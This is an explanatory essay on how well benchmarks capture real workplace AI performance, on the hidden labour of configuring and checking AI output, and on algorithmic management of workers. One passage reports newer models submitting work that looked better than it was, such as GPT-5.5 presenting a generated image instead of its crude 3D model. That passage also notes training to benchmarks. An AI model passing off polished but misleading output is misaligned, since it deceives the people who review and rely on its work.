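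The other three fields draw on different research. The activity field follows the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who argued that the same problem becomes different work in different professions. A table of figures might be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, so the designer should name the activity. Hua and colleagues sorted O*NET's task statements into 18 activities that can be used for this, including design, inspection and record-keeping. The required work product comes from research on how people pass work to one another. A correct figure with no source is little use to a reviewer who has to check it. The evaluated result comes from the theory of educational testing, which treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score rather than of the test itself.

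### What the score leaves unchecked

No score checks everything a workplace might want. Hua and colleagues call an omission an *evaluation gap* if the task's instructions or the benchmark's own claims require something that the score doesn't check. For example, the clerk's test item might say to enter the quantity received, while the script checks only the supplier code and the amount. They call an omission a *scope boundary* if the requirement comes only from the wider workflow, such as when an office would also expect a note of the phone call to the warehouse but neither the item nor the benchmark's claims mention one.

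The grant task excludes approval and filing, and its public checklist also omits two points in the request. The form must work for every type of applicant, and conflicts of interest are exempt from the rule that each topic needs a yes-or-no question. GDPval's main scores come from experts who compare whole deliverables, however, and they could still notice if a form got either point wrong.

The distinction helps show what a designer got wrong, but it matters less to an employer. A designer can remove a gap by claiming less for the benchmark, but the employer then knows no more about the AI than before.

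OfficeQA Pro tests whether AI can answer questions from a large archive of US Treasury Bulletins. For one question about national defence spending, the AI has to find monthly figures reported in 1940 and 1953 and adjust for inflation. The scorer checks only the final number. A correct answer to a calculation like this is unlikely to be a lucky guess, but the AI might have remembered some of the figures instead of finding them. This is a different kind of evaluation gap, because the benchmark is meant to test reasoning grounded in documents. Hua and colleagues suggest asking for the tables and extracted values along with the answer.

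Their clearest example comes from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark made by Mercor. The AI has to write a script that uploads a file of user records, users.csv, to a storage service. Six automated tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three bad versions of the script, and all three passed all six tests. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. When Hua and colleagues added a single line comparing the uploaded rows with users.csv, the three bad scripts failed and the benchmark's own solution still passed.

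They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type, called Integration tasks, to see whether the tests checked the output against the source data. The tests checked everything that the source determined in 12 tasks, some of it in 10 and none of it in three. So in 13 of the 25 tasks, a script could change data from the source and still pass.

Two authors coded the tasks separately and agreed on 21 of the 25, a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the other four by checking them against the written definitions, then tightened those definitions. A third author's codes then matched all 25. This match is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be on new tasks, because the definitions had just been revised to fit these ones.

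The weak tests were mostly for tasks that produced many records. Of the 12 fully checked tasks, 10 produced a single record or value, while 11 of the other 13 produced many records. In one task, the AI was supposed to archive tickets from a customer support system. A script passed all 14 tests without ever contacting the system. It uploaded a file containing only column headings and reported zero tickets.

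Hua and colleagues ran altered scripts for only two tasks and judged the rest by reading the code. They also didn't look at how often AI agents submit such scripts. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a June score of 65.5% for that model. Most of the model's passing scripts may well have moved the right data, but the score doesn't show whether they did.

Some newer benchmarks check deliverables against the source. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page also lists a set of 120 legal tasks in which a deliverable gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every other criterion.

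### Code that passes the tests

In open-source projects, volunteers or staff known as maintainers decide whether to accept a programmer's change, and they can reject one that passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 such projects, omits this decision and uses automated tests to judge each change.

Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time accepted only 68% of them.

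METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers objected that some changes didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Under Hua and colleagues' rule, a change that passes without fixing the problem exposes an evaluation gap, because the benchmark is presented as a test of whether the problem is solved. Poor style is closer to a scope boundary, though either flaw would give a maintainer more work.

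The comparison was hard on the AI because each model had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again. METR also thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults. But the comparison was lenient too, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening, but this largely disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available at release.

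These models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones. But benchmark designers have taken up the idea. Artificial Analysis runs a version of FrontierCode, a benchmark of 132 tasks in real open-source projects. The benchmark scores an agent's change on whether a maintainer would merge it.

### How much of the setting survives

Benchmarks differ a great deal in which features of the workplace they keep. The table compares five benchmarks and the tests Epoch AI ran on its own staff's work.

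| Test | What the AI starts with | What it hands over | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | A question and a fixed archive | A number | Comparison with the correct number |
| SWE-bench Verified | A reported problem and the project's code | A code change | Automated tests |
| APEX-SWE Integration | Data files and running services | A script and the changes it makes | Automated tests |
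| GDPval | A detailed request, often with files | A document, spreadsheet or similar | Experts' blind comparisons with a professional's work |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | A finished freelance project | Human judges' comparisons with a professional's work |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Jobs for which it must gather context | Work of the kind Epoch's staff produce | Epoch's standards for employees |

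GDPval keeps the product of professional work but removes much of what leads up to it. It excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software, or extensive unwritten knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what the task is often takes effort in real jobs, whereas GDPval puts the full context in the request.

GDPval tested how much a complete brief matters by cutting its requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on them, and had particular trouble working out the missing context. This is fairly direct evidence that a complete brief makes the work easier for AI. It presumably helps people too, but the experiment doesn't show whether a professional's work would have suffered as much.

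When GDPval came out in 2025, experts rated 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's. Later models passed 50%, and the best reached about 74%. Artificial Analysis now gives the same tasks to AI agents that can browse the web, and ranks them with Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1866, about ten points ahead of models from Meta and Moonshot, a gap well within the margin of error. The scale's fixed point is another AI model, set at 1600, so the ratings show how models compare with one another but not with a professional.

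Doing well in these comparisons also doesn't translate directly into time saved, because somebody has to check the AI's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time, T, when a professional tries the AI once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a deliverable, and reviewing its work took 109 minutes. A professional working alone took 404 minutes. GPT-5 had a 39% chance of beating the professional, and the calculation assumes that the professional does the work alone in the other 61% of cases. The expected total is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times faster than the professionals, but using it made the whole job only 1.12 times faster.

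Even an AI that won every comparison would make the job only about 3.6 times faster if somebody still spent 109 minutes checking each result. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since people would get quicker at checking, and colleagues already review each other's work. But it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables would have been catastrophic if used.

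### The Remote Labor Index

The tasks in the Remote Labor Index keep more of the original job. According to 新智元, the projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. They include architecture, jewellery design, animation and data analysis. A project counts as automated only if human judges consider the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's.

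The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six of 240 projects. AI was already doing very well on many tests with neater questions, so people who believed that realistic work would resist automation could reasonably point to this result. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, but only on the 218 projects it had attempted before US export controls interrupted the test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which would be 38 of the full 240. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

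So the low score in 2025 was a poor guide to how long AI would be unable to do this work. Realistic files, long projects and demanding judges kept scores low for only about a year. AI still fails most of the projects, but that doesn't mean they have some property that will keep AI from completing them later.

Part of the rise came from changes in how people run the models. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project and a computer with over 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The Center also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project instead of the default $50. The effect of these changes can't be separated from that of better models. But a company that wanted to automate the work would presumably make similar changes, so the rise is just as relevant to jobs.

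Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. In July they still couldn't transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they could finish in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that take people hours. On GDPval in 2025, by contrast, models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours.

The rise is weaker evidence about work like the clerk's. A client who hires a freelancer on Upwork has to explain the project to a stranger, so the work has already been described in a brief. In the Center's set-up, the agent has this brief, the files and the AI critic, but no client to ask. The clerk with the missing gloves had no brief that covered the problem, and solved it by phoning people. An agent might manage that too, but the Remote Labor Index doesn't test it.

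Claude Fable 5.2 completed about two in five freelance projects to a professional's standard, but it fell short of Epoch's employee standard when Hong tested it. The Epoch tasks involve gathering more context, which may explain some of the difference, but the tasks and scoring methods also differ in other ways.

### Prediction without resemblance

Suppose a company gives applicants for the clerk's job a ten-minute arithmetic test. The test isn't much like the job, but that doesn't matter if people who do well on it tend to become better clerks. Psychologists call this *predictive validity*. Defenders of benchmarks can similarly argue that a test of AI needn't include phone calls and missing delivery notes if the scores predict which systems will cope with them.

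Hua and colleagues accept that a simple test with proven predictive validity in some area of work can support rankings and forecasts there, and that researchers can run a benchmark before anyone puts the AI into a workplace. They ask for a record of the setting and the work product when somebody treats the score as a sample of the job. So Suchman's argument can't rule out that an artificial benchmark predicts well, but whether a given benchmark does depends on the evidence.

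Some evidence suggests that general scores predict which models do best on real work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, with scores of 166 and 164. The same two models led when Hong and colleagues tried six models on Epoch's own work. This is encouraging, but it is one small comparison. The index also hides differences that matter to a buyer, since Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra in software engineering and behind it in mathematics.

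Even benchmarks that aim to be realistic can rank models differently. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, Claude Fable 5.2 has a rating of 1830, slightly below Claude Opus 5.5's 1866, and the margins of error overlap. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, almost twice Opus 5.5's score of about 21%. The GDPval ratings alone give no reason to expect this gap. At least one of the two benchmarks must be a poor guide to which model is better at some kinds of work.

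Predicting what share of a job AI can do is much harder, partly because scores depend heavily on the scoring rule and the choice of tasks. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business school cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% with credit for each correct part of an answer, but 50% when every part had to be correct. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists a top score of 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced another new benchmark of professional work in November, on which the best model then scored 12%. They deliberately chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to be most valuable, and they think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET. None of these percentages is an estimate of how much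 of a profession AI could take over.

A forecaster could try to correct for this by checking how benchmark scores have related to real performance in the past. The Center for AI Safety tried something similar with an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge until its verdicts on four older models matched the human judges' overall rate of about 3%. When the Center applied the judge to two newer models, the judge still put the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90). But it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and gave Opus 4.8 more than double the human judges' score.

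One reason was that the newer models produced work that looked better than it was. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its crude 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to catch this. Any correction based on older systems could have the same problem. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, much as schools coach students for the SAT, which can raise a score without improving anything else.

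Benchmarks are also harder to check than hiring tests. An employer can compare a hiring test with the later performance of hundreds of people, but only a few leading AI models exist at any time, and many come from the same companies. Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so if researchers compare models from several years, nearly any two tests will appear to predict each other. To find out whether a benchmark helps a company choose between current models, researchers would need to compare models of a similar age on the same real work.

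Market data could help with the larger forecasts. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Since the Remote Labor Index also uses projects from Upwork, researchers could check whether demand fell most in the fields where scores on the index rose fastest. They would also have to account for other reasons clients stop hiring, and for clients who commission more because AI has made the work cheaper.

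A company with an accounts office could run a smaller check by giving several agents last month's invoices and seeing whether the agents with the best benchmark scores also make the best payment decisions. But it would have to give them the records as they stood when each invoice arrived. By the end of the month the clerk has usually corrected the order and filed the email, so the later records already contain the answers the agents are supposed to work out.

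## What workers do to make AI usable in a particular workplace

A trial on last month's invoices could help a company choose an AI agent, but somebody would still have to adapt it to the office. The clerk might have to tell it that one supplier ships in two lots, learn what kinds of mistake it makes, and check its payments before approving them. Task lists and most benchmark scores don't account for this work.

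### Configuration work

In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) give that name to the labour workers do to make a general AI system usable for a particular professional task. They followed eight final-year Master's students at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, for seven months from September 2024. The students also had professional experience, for example as legal interns or research assistants. They gave the researchers more than 600 of their conversations with AI and 400 pages of notes, and discussed their work in 30 hours of group meetings. The researchers held these meetings away from the students' workplaces, where people often hide or play down their use of AI.

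The students had to split their work into pieces. Alice, a legal intern, found that the AI couldn't handle something she did as one smooth action, so she had to "dissect every part" and go step by step. If she explained the whole job first, it tried to do everything at once. Constance, an economics research assistant, got worse answers when she supplied too many documents, and started using many separate chats. Taylor's managers also divided work into pieces, but they did it in advance and for other people, whereas these students did it for themselves, often after the AI had failed at the whole task. The students also learned about their jobs by doing this. Guillaume, who worked in urban planning, had expected his work to be standardised enough for the AI to handle quickly, and found that it wasn't.

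Writing prompts and checking answers then added small jobs to the students' day. ChatGPT made writing faster but gave them more to read, and they found its errors harder to catch when it sounded like a lawyer or an economist. Some moved to tasks they could check easily, such as coding, because code either runs or doesn't. But code that runs can still do the wrong thing, like the APEX-SWE scripts that uploaded the wrong data. Tobias liked to add "this is very important for my work" to his prompts, though he couldn't tell whether it helped. Nobody enjoyed any of this, which surprised the researchers. "I just want the machine to do it," said Guillaume, the most playful user in the group.

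Over the months the students adjusted to ChatGPT's limits. Camille, another legal intern, compared it to an intern who never learns. A real intern would revise an email five times without being told, but she had to keep reminding ChatGPT of its instructions. Some students preferred ChatGPT to a colleague for certain tasks because it was outside the workplace. Charlotte got nervous before phone calls in English, her second language, so she had ChatGPT write her a short script. She rarely looked at it, but having it made her feel prepared, and she didn't have to tell anyone at work that she needed notes.

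The last change was that routine work became less satisfying. Guillaume said the tasks he gave to the AI hadn't bored him before he started using it. When Constance was learning to code without ChatGPT, getting something to work had felt like "a real event". She came to rely on the AI for all her coding, and felt like "just an interface for code that's already been written". Agnès worried that she was spending too much time on literature reviews, which the AI made easier, and not enough on thinking.

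Eight students at an elite university are a narrow group, and some of their trouble came from inexperience. Agnès, for example, sometimes got stuck because she didn't know a subject well enough to ask a better question. The study had no comparison group without AI, so some of the boredom might have set in anyway after months of similar tasks. Alcaras and Ricci say that later groups, including one of mid-career artists and cultural workers, support their findings, but they don't expect every worker to experience all four changes. They don't measure how many hours this work took.

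### Checking work before it goes to a client

People who send AI-assisted work to a client have to be able to defend it, while the students could often settle for an answer that was good enough. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 27 workers in 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, conducted between July and October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

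For these workers, checking a draft was usually harder than producing it. A financial consultant said that jobs which used to take two hours now took thirty or forty minutes. Abdulhamid and colleagues use the term *release work* for the checking that makes a draft defensible before it leaves the firm. At a Kenyan law firm, a librarian checked with the official Gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had updated a law. A partner there told staff to treat AI answers only as a starting point and to go back to the statutes. A sales lead at another company clicked on the sources ChatGPT had cited and kept getting "404" errors. The answer seemed right, but the sales lead still had to find real references to defend it.

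Some workers gave the same prompt to several AI tools and compared the answers. This helped them spot doubtful claims, but when the tools disagreed, someone still had to choose between the answers. Others refused to hand certain decisions over to AI. The head of research at a printing firm was happy for AI to analyse figures, but said that financial decisions "still remain with me".

Release work overlaps with articulation work, since the law firm's partner, librarian and other staff had to coordinate their checking. Abdulhamid and colleagues distinguish the two because one person can do release work alone, and does it in case somebody outside the firm asks questions. K and R, who used no AI, had a similar concern when they tried to complete a payment file that an auditor might open.

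### When the output doesn't fit the place

Workers also had to fix output that was wrong for their country, language or customers. The law partner found some answers "really Americanised". Even an AI tool with internet access missed a scanned Kenyan case that changed how lawyers should read a statute. A colleague asked for the creation story of the Meru, a people in Kenya, got a new version after each correction, and could not tell which was right.

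The chief executive of an outdoor recreation company gave up on AI speech because it handled "London" and "Everest" better than local place names. The founder of an IT company cloned his voice, but the copy had a British or American accent.

Many repairs were simple. Workers rewrote drafts to sound like themselves, switched tools, or added more local detail to the prompt, such as the exact mountain for a hiking itinerary. A business adviser who presented a weekly radio segment got topics from ChatGPT, then searched for real examples from Hausa-speaking entrepreneurs. The AI still saved some effort in such cases, but a person had to supply what made the result useful to its audience.

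Abdulhamid and colleagues recruited only people who used AI for work at least three times a week. This would exclude anyone who had stopped using AI because the repairs were too much trouble, so the study may understate how often the effort isn't worth it. All of the legal examples come from one firm, whose seven staff make up about a quarter of the sample.

The tools are also old. Some workers were using a version of ChatGPT whose knowledge ended around September 2021. Current systems that search the web should have less trouble with recent laws and missing sources, and they may also be able to read a scanned court case once someone finds it. But if the only copy is on paper in a Nairobi filing cabinet, someone has to scan it before even a better model can use it.

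### Hidden use

Employers may not know how much of this work their staff are doing, because many workers don't say that they use AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 19 workers in fields such as law, accounting and software between December 2024 and January 2025. A trainee solicitor avoided the subject with older colleagues, who she thought looked down on AI. A cybersecurity engineer didn't want to admit to using it while the company's AI policy was still a draft. A social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet without telling her, and said she thought he was a genius.

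Workers had reasons besides shame for not mentioning their use of AI. Some took pride in removing the signs of it, which they saw as proof that they had more expertise in their field than the AI. One lecturer checked his own writing against his list of words, including "delves", that suggest a student has used AI. Others didn't find the subject interesting. A professor of digital business said she wouldn't talk to colleagues about how she uses Google or Excel either.

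When people don't talk about how they use AI, it is harder for them to learn from one another. One software engineer found out at a team meeting that AI could write *unit tests*, which check small parts of a program, and said this hadn't occurred to him. Without such conversations, several people may separately work out the same prompts and discover the same errors, much like the Xerox technician who kept a private cheat sheet.

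When workers hide their use of AI, managers also can't easily judge how much work it involves. A manager who gets a report early may not know that AI drafted it, or that the worker spent an hour checking it. Xia and colleagues left out people whose employers ban AI, who presumably have even more reason to hide their use.

### How much extra work there is

*A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025), which includes one of the few estimates of this work, describes an AI agent at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Each morning the agent reads the notes of patients who have had a type of cancer immunotherapy and looks for side effects, which can appear weeks or months after treatment. A person reviews whatever it finds.

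The team spent more than 80% of its effort on work other than the model and its prompts, including connecting the agent to patient records, testing it, showing that it was worth the money, watching for changes in its performance, and settling who was responsible for what. Creating a reliable set of test cases took about six months. Two people labelled each note, and a cancer doctor resolved their disagreements. They had to decide, for instance, how to label a diagnosis that a doctor was only considering. After the agent passed its tests, it ran for three months in a "silent mode", in which the team checked its alerts without showing them to other clinicians.

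Some of this work made the system simpler. The developers had planned to analyse notes in real time, until they considered how the hospital would use the results. The hospital wanted to register patients with side effects in a *biobank*, a store of samples for research, and had 96 hours to do it. A daily run was therefore enough, and the developers could use data the hospital already collected instead of building a new connection.

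The 80% figure is an estimate of how one team divided its effort. Gallifant and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had worked on the project, but they don't mention a log of hours. The figure covers the work of building and introducing the agent, so it doesn't measure how much time a clinician spends checking each result. It also includes security and data work that a hospital would need for most new software. In *5 ‘heavy lifts’ of deploying AI agents*, Kellogg told Walsh that the same tasks might need less attention in a field such as retail.

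A percentage like this can also rise when the total work falls. Suppose a team spends 20 hours on the model and 80 on the rest of the work. If a better model cuts the 20 hours to 10, the total drops from 100 hours to 90, but the share spent on the rest rises from 80% to about 89%.

METR, the group that had maintainers review AI-written code, also ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affects the time programmers take. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task, and they recorded how long it took. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and most of the programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

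Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted larger savings: economists said 39% and machine learning experts said 38%.

Screen recordings gave some idea of where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the AI (4% of their time), and review and clean up its output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

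The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew more about, and some said the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the project. This fits the idea that explaining a familiar job can take longer than doing it. But Becker and colleagues warn against putting much weight on any one explanation because the sample is too small. They also think AI might well save time on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

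METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The table shows the results from METR (2026).

| Group | Effect of allowing AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
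| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks on which he couldn't use AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some programmers ran several agents at once, which made it hard for them to tell how long each task had taken.

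So AI probably did speed up experienced programmers by early 2026, though this trial can't show by how much. Both trials measured total time, so AI could have saved time overall even if checking and prompting still added a good deal of work.

METR (2025) thought the first trial's evidence that people are poor at estimating how much time AI saves them was more robust than its evidence that AI slowed them down. This is a reason to be careful with the Kenyan and Nigerian interviews, including the consultant who said two hours had become thirty or forty minutes, and with workers who say that AI is more trouble than it's worth. Workers can describe the checks they make, but they may be bad at guessing how long the job would have taken without AI.

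### Will this work go away?

Much of this work made up for faults that developers have since reduced. An AI system that can search the web is less likely to be two years out of date, and an agent that can open the relevant files needs less explanation from the user. Epoch AI has partly automated making simple charts, which now leaves little for a person to configure. Even in 2024, Constance got satisfactory help with formatting documents from short, careless prompts.

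Becker and colleagues also expected more reliable AI to help programmers like those they had studied. They had early evidence that agents could often write the core of a change but left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. These are fairly ordinary things for a developer to improve. Some of the hospital's costs also won't recur in full, because later projects can reuse its secure data systems and approval process.

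Alcaras and Ricci give a reason to expect some of the labour to last. A general system isn't designed for any particular job, so somebody has to specify what the job is and decide whether the result suits it. That seems right, but we can't infer from it how long this work will take, since a worker might need ten prompts with one system and a single sentence with the next.

Specialised tools also seem to need plenty of fitting, which suggests that generality isn't the main problem. For *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, Kupferschmidt and O'Doherty (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians who had piloted AI for writing notes, using either a general model or one trained on past clinical documents. The clinicians worked in very different ways, and the researchers concluded that clinicians and AI systems would have to learn from each other.

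England's National Health Service had similar trouble with AI for chest scans and X-rays, a much more specialised tool than a chatbot. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* covers a programme for 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Buying and introducing the tools took longer than planned, partly because the trusts had different computer systems, data and approval rules, and partly because staff were already busy. These studies make it more likely that workplaces will keep needing people to make AI usable, but they also suggest that much of this work comes with any new system, general-purpose or specialised.

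Better models can even create work. The hospital team found that it had to keep testing its agent because AI suppliers released updates every month, and an update could change how the agent behaved. It also had to rebuild parts of its software every few months as the available tools changed. Automated tests could reduce this work, but somebody has to update the test cases and investigate failures.

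Release work may last longest, because it depends on who is accountable for mistakes. The partner at the Kenyan law firm is responsible for the firm's advice even if the AI is nearly always right. A very reliable system might let the firm check only a sample of documents, or stop checking low-stakes work. But mistakes in polished work can take longer to find, as with GPT-5.5's bathroom design.

Most likely, workers will spend less time on prompts and routine corrections, but checking will still take substantial time wherever mistakes have serious consequences. To find out how fast each is changing, researchers would have to time the same people doing similar work with successive models, and record prompting, checking and correction separately. They might not need to have anyone work without AI, which programmers in METR's research increasingly refused to do.

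## How algorithmic management records and directs work

Researchers have to arrange to time people to learn how long they spend prompting and checking AI, but many employers already have software that times their staff. These employers use the results to set targets, assign work and decide whom to keep. Clerks may work differently if a record of their work affects their pay, whereas a task list in a government database gives them no reason to change.

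*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on this kind of software, drawing on more than 1,100 articles. It covers how employers use algorithms to control workers and how workers respond, whereas most management researchers had asked whether algorithms make companies more efficient.

### Direction, evaluation and discipline

Their framework comes from Richard Edwards's 1979 book *Contested Terrain*, which divides an employer's control over work into three parts. *Direction* means specifying what workers should do, in what order, how fast and how accurately. *Evaluation* means reviewing what they did, and *discipline* means rewarding or punishing them to get them to cooperate. The workplace is contested terrain because workers resist this control to keep some independence, and their resistance may change how the workplace runs.

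An assembly line brings work to each person at a set speed, so supervisors don't have to hurry people along. Edwards wrote that the worker became "nearly as much locked in place as the machinery". A bureaucracy relies more on written rules and job descriptions to direct workers. The table compares both with algorithmic control.

| | Assembly line | Bureaucracy | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The machinery sets the task and the pace | Job descriptions, rules, checklists and scripts | Restricting what workers can see or do, and recommending actions |
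| Evaluation | Output, accuracy and time away from the line | Supervisors' judgments and performance metrics | Recording activity in detail, and rating workers |
| Discipline | Other people are waiting to take the job | Promotion and better pay, or dismissal under the rules | Replacing workers quickly, and rewarding them as they work |

Workplaces often combine the three. A warehouse worker may have a job description, a conveyor belt and a scanner that times every trip to the shelves.

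### Six ways to control work with software

Software can *restrict* what workers do without a manager having to step in. One hospital used it to limit when pharmacy assistants could load stock into a dispensing robot, so that patients waiting for prescriptions came first. This helped the patients but made the assistants' work more intense.

When software *recommends* an action, workers can in principle ignore it. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning to suggest which messages to answer first. The word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Prioritizing messages that contained it helped cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39.

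Salespeople at a telecommunications company got much less from a machine-learning model's recommendations. They couldn't see what the recommendations were based on, and the recommendations often conflicted with their own view of which customers would buy. Because they earned commission, they pretended to comply but kept working as before. The company eventually fired many of them.

*Recording* can be extremely detailed. Workers in one large warehouse carried handheld scanners that recorded when they were late and when they searched a bin that didn't contain the right item. Software combined these records into a score and alerted a manager if the score stayed low. The scanner counted a failed search whether the worker had made a mistake or someone had stocked the shelf incorrectly. Employers have a strong financial reason to collect such data. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving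 each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million.

*Rating* combines opinions with records. One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" score based on ratings from managers, colleagues and clients, and on how well the contractor kept to budgets and deadlines. Contractors with high scores got better access to new projects. Care.com, a website for finding carers, gave its "CarePro" label to carers who kept a high star rating and answered 75% of messages within 24 hours, and displayed their profiles more prominently.

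Kellogg and colleagues call fast or automatic dismissal *replacing*. Uber could immediately shut out drivers whose passenger ratings and acceptance rates were low. Upwork, the freelance marketplace, closed the accounts of people who regularly submitted proposals but didn't win projects.

*Rewarding* can be just as quick. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks, most tasks averaged about $1 to $2 an hour, but a few paid $10 to $20. Workers took the better-paid tasks quickly, so they had to choose between accepting a poor task now and watching for a better one. Some employers turn rewards into a game. One sales office put up large screens with a basketball animation, in which closing a deal with a warm lead counted as a layup and a cold call as a jump shot.

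### What is new about control by algorithm

Managers have long given orders, kept records and fired people. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make this control more comprehensive, instantaneous, interactive and opaque.

A *comprehensive* system covers behaviour that was once too hard to measure. Management consultancies used to tell staff to collaborate, but collaboration hardly affected evaluations because nobody could measure it. Software can now analyse the language in a team's chat. An *instantaneous* system responds while people are still working, whereas piece rates in a factory might change every couple of months. Uber, for example, prompted drivers to go home when three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe.

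An *interactive* system takes in data from many people, including customers. Hotel managers could use TripAdvisor reviews to judge staff, who then had to meet both guests' expectations and the hotel's own standards, which often differed. An *opaque* system is hard for workers to understand. Companies may keep the details secret, most workers lack the technical training to follow them, and even specialists can't fully explain what some machine-learning systems do.

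Algorithms can also leave workers with no manager to appeal to. A supervisor enforcing a written rule can usually make an exception. The factory managers who learned that a forklift driver had pocketed a production card were delighted, because they could see why he had done it. A system that scored him on how promptly he delivered cards would have recorded only a delay.

These systems still need people to keep them working, and Kellogg and colleagues describe three kinds of job that have developed as a result. *Curators* clean and sort data or remove offensive posts from social media, often on low pay and short contracts. *Brokers* explain an algorithm's output to colleagues and persuade them to use it. *Articulators* coordinate the system with other people's work and deal with its failures, which is articulation work in Strauss's sense. When Uber's software couldn't tell whether a driver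 who had shaved off his beard was the man in the photo on file, online workers compared the pictures and decided.

People in these jobs can weaken an employer's control as well as strengthen it. One police force appointed intelligence officers to get other officers to act on a system's crime predictions, but the intelligence officers began to direct them according to their own, largely subjective, interpretations instead.

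### How workers resist

Much of the resistance the review describes is quiet. Some Uber drivers waited in residential areas to avoid passengers coming out of bars, and logged off frequently to avoid long trips. Workers at a sales company refused to learn the rules of a game their employer had designed for them. Airbnb could penalise hosts for turning down short stays, so hosts who preferred long ones set filters that kept short-stay guests from finding them.

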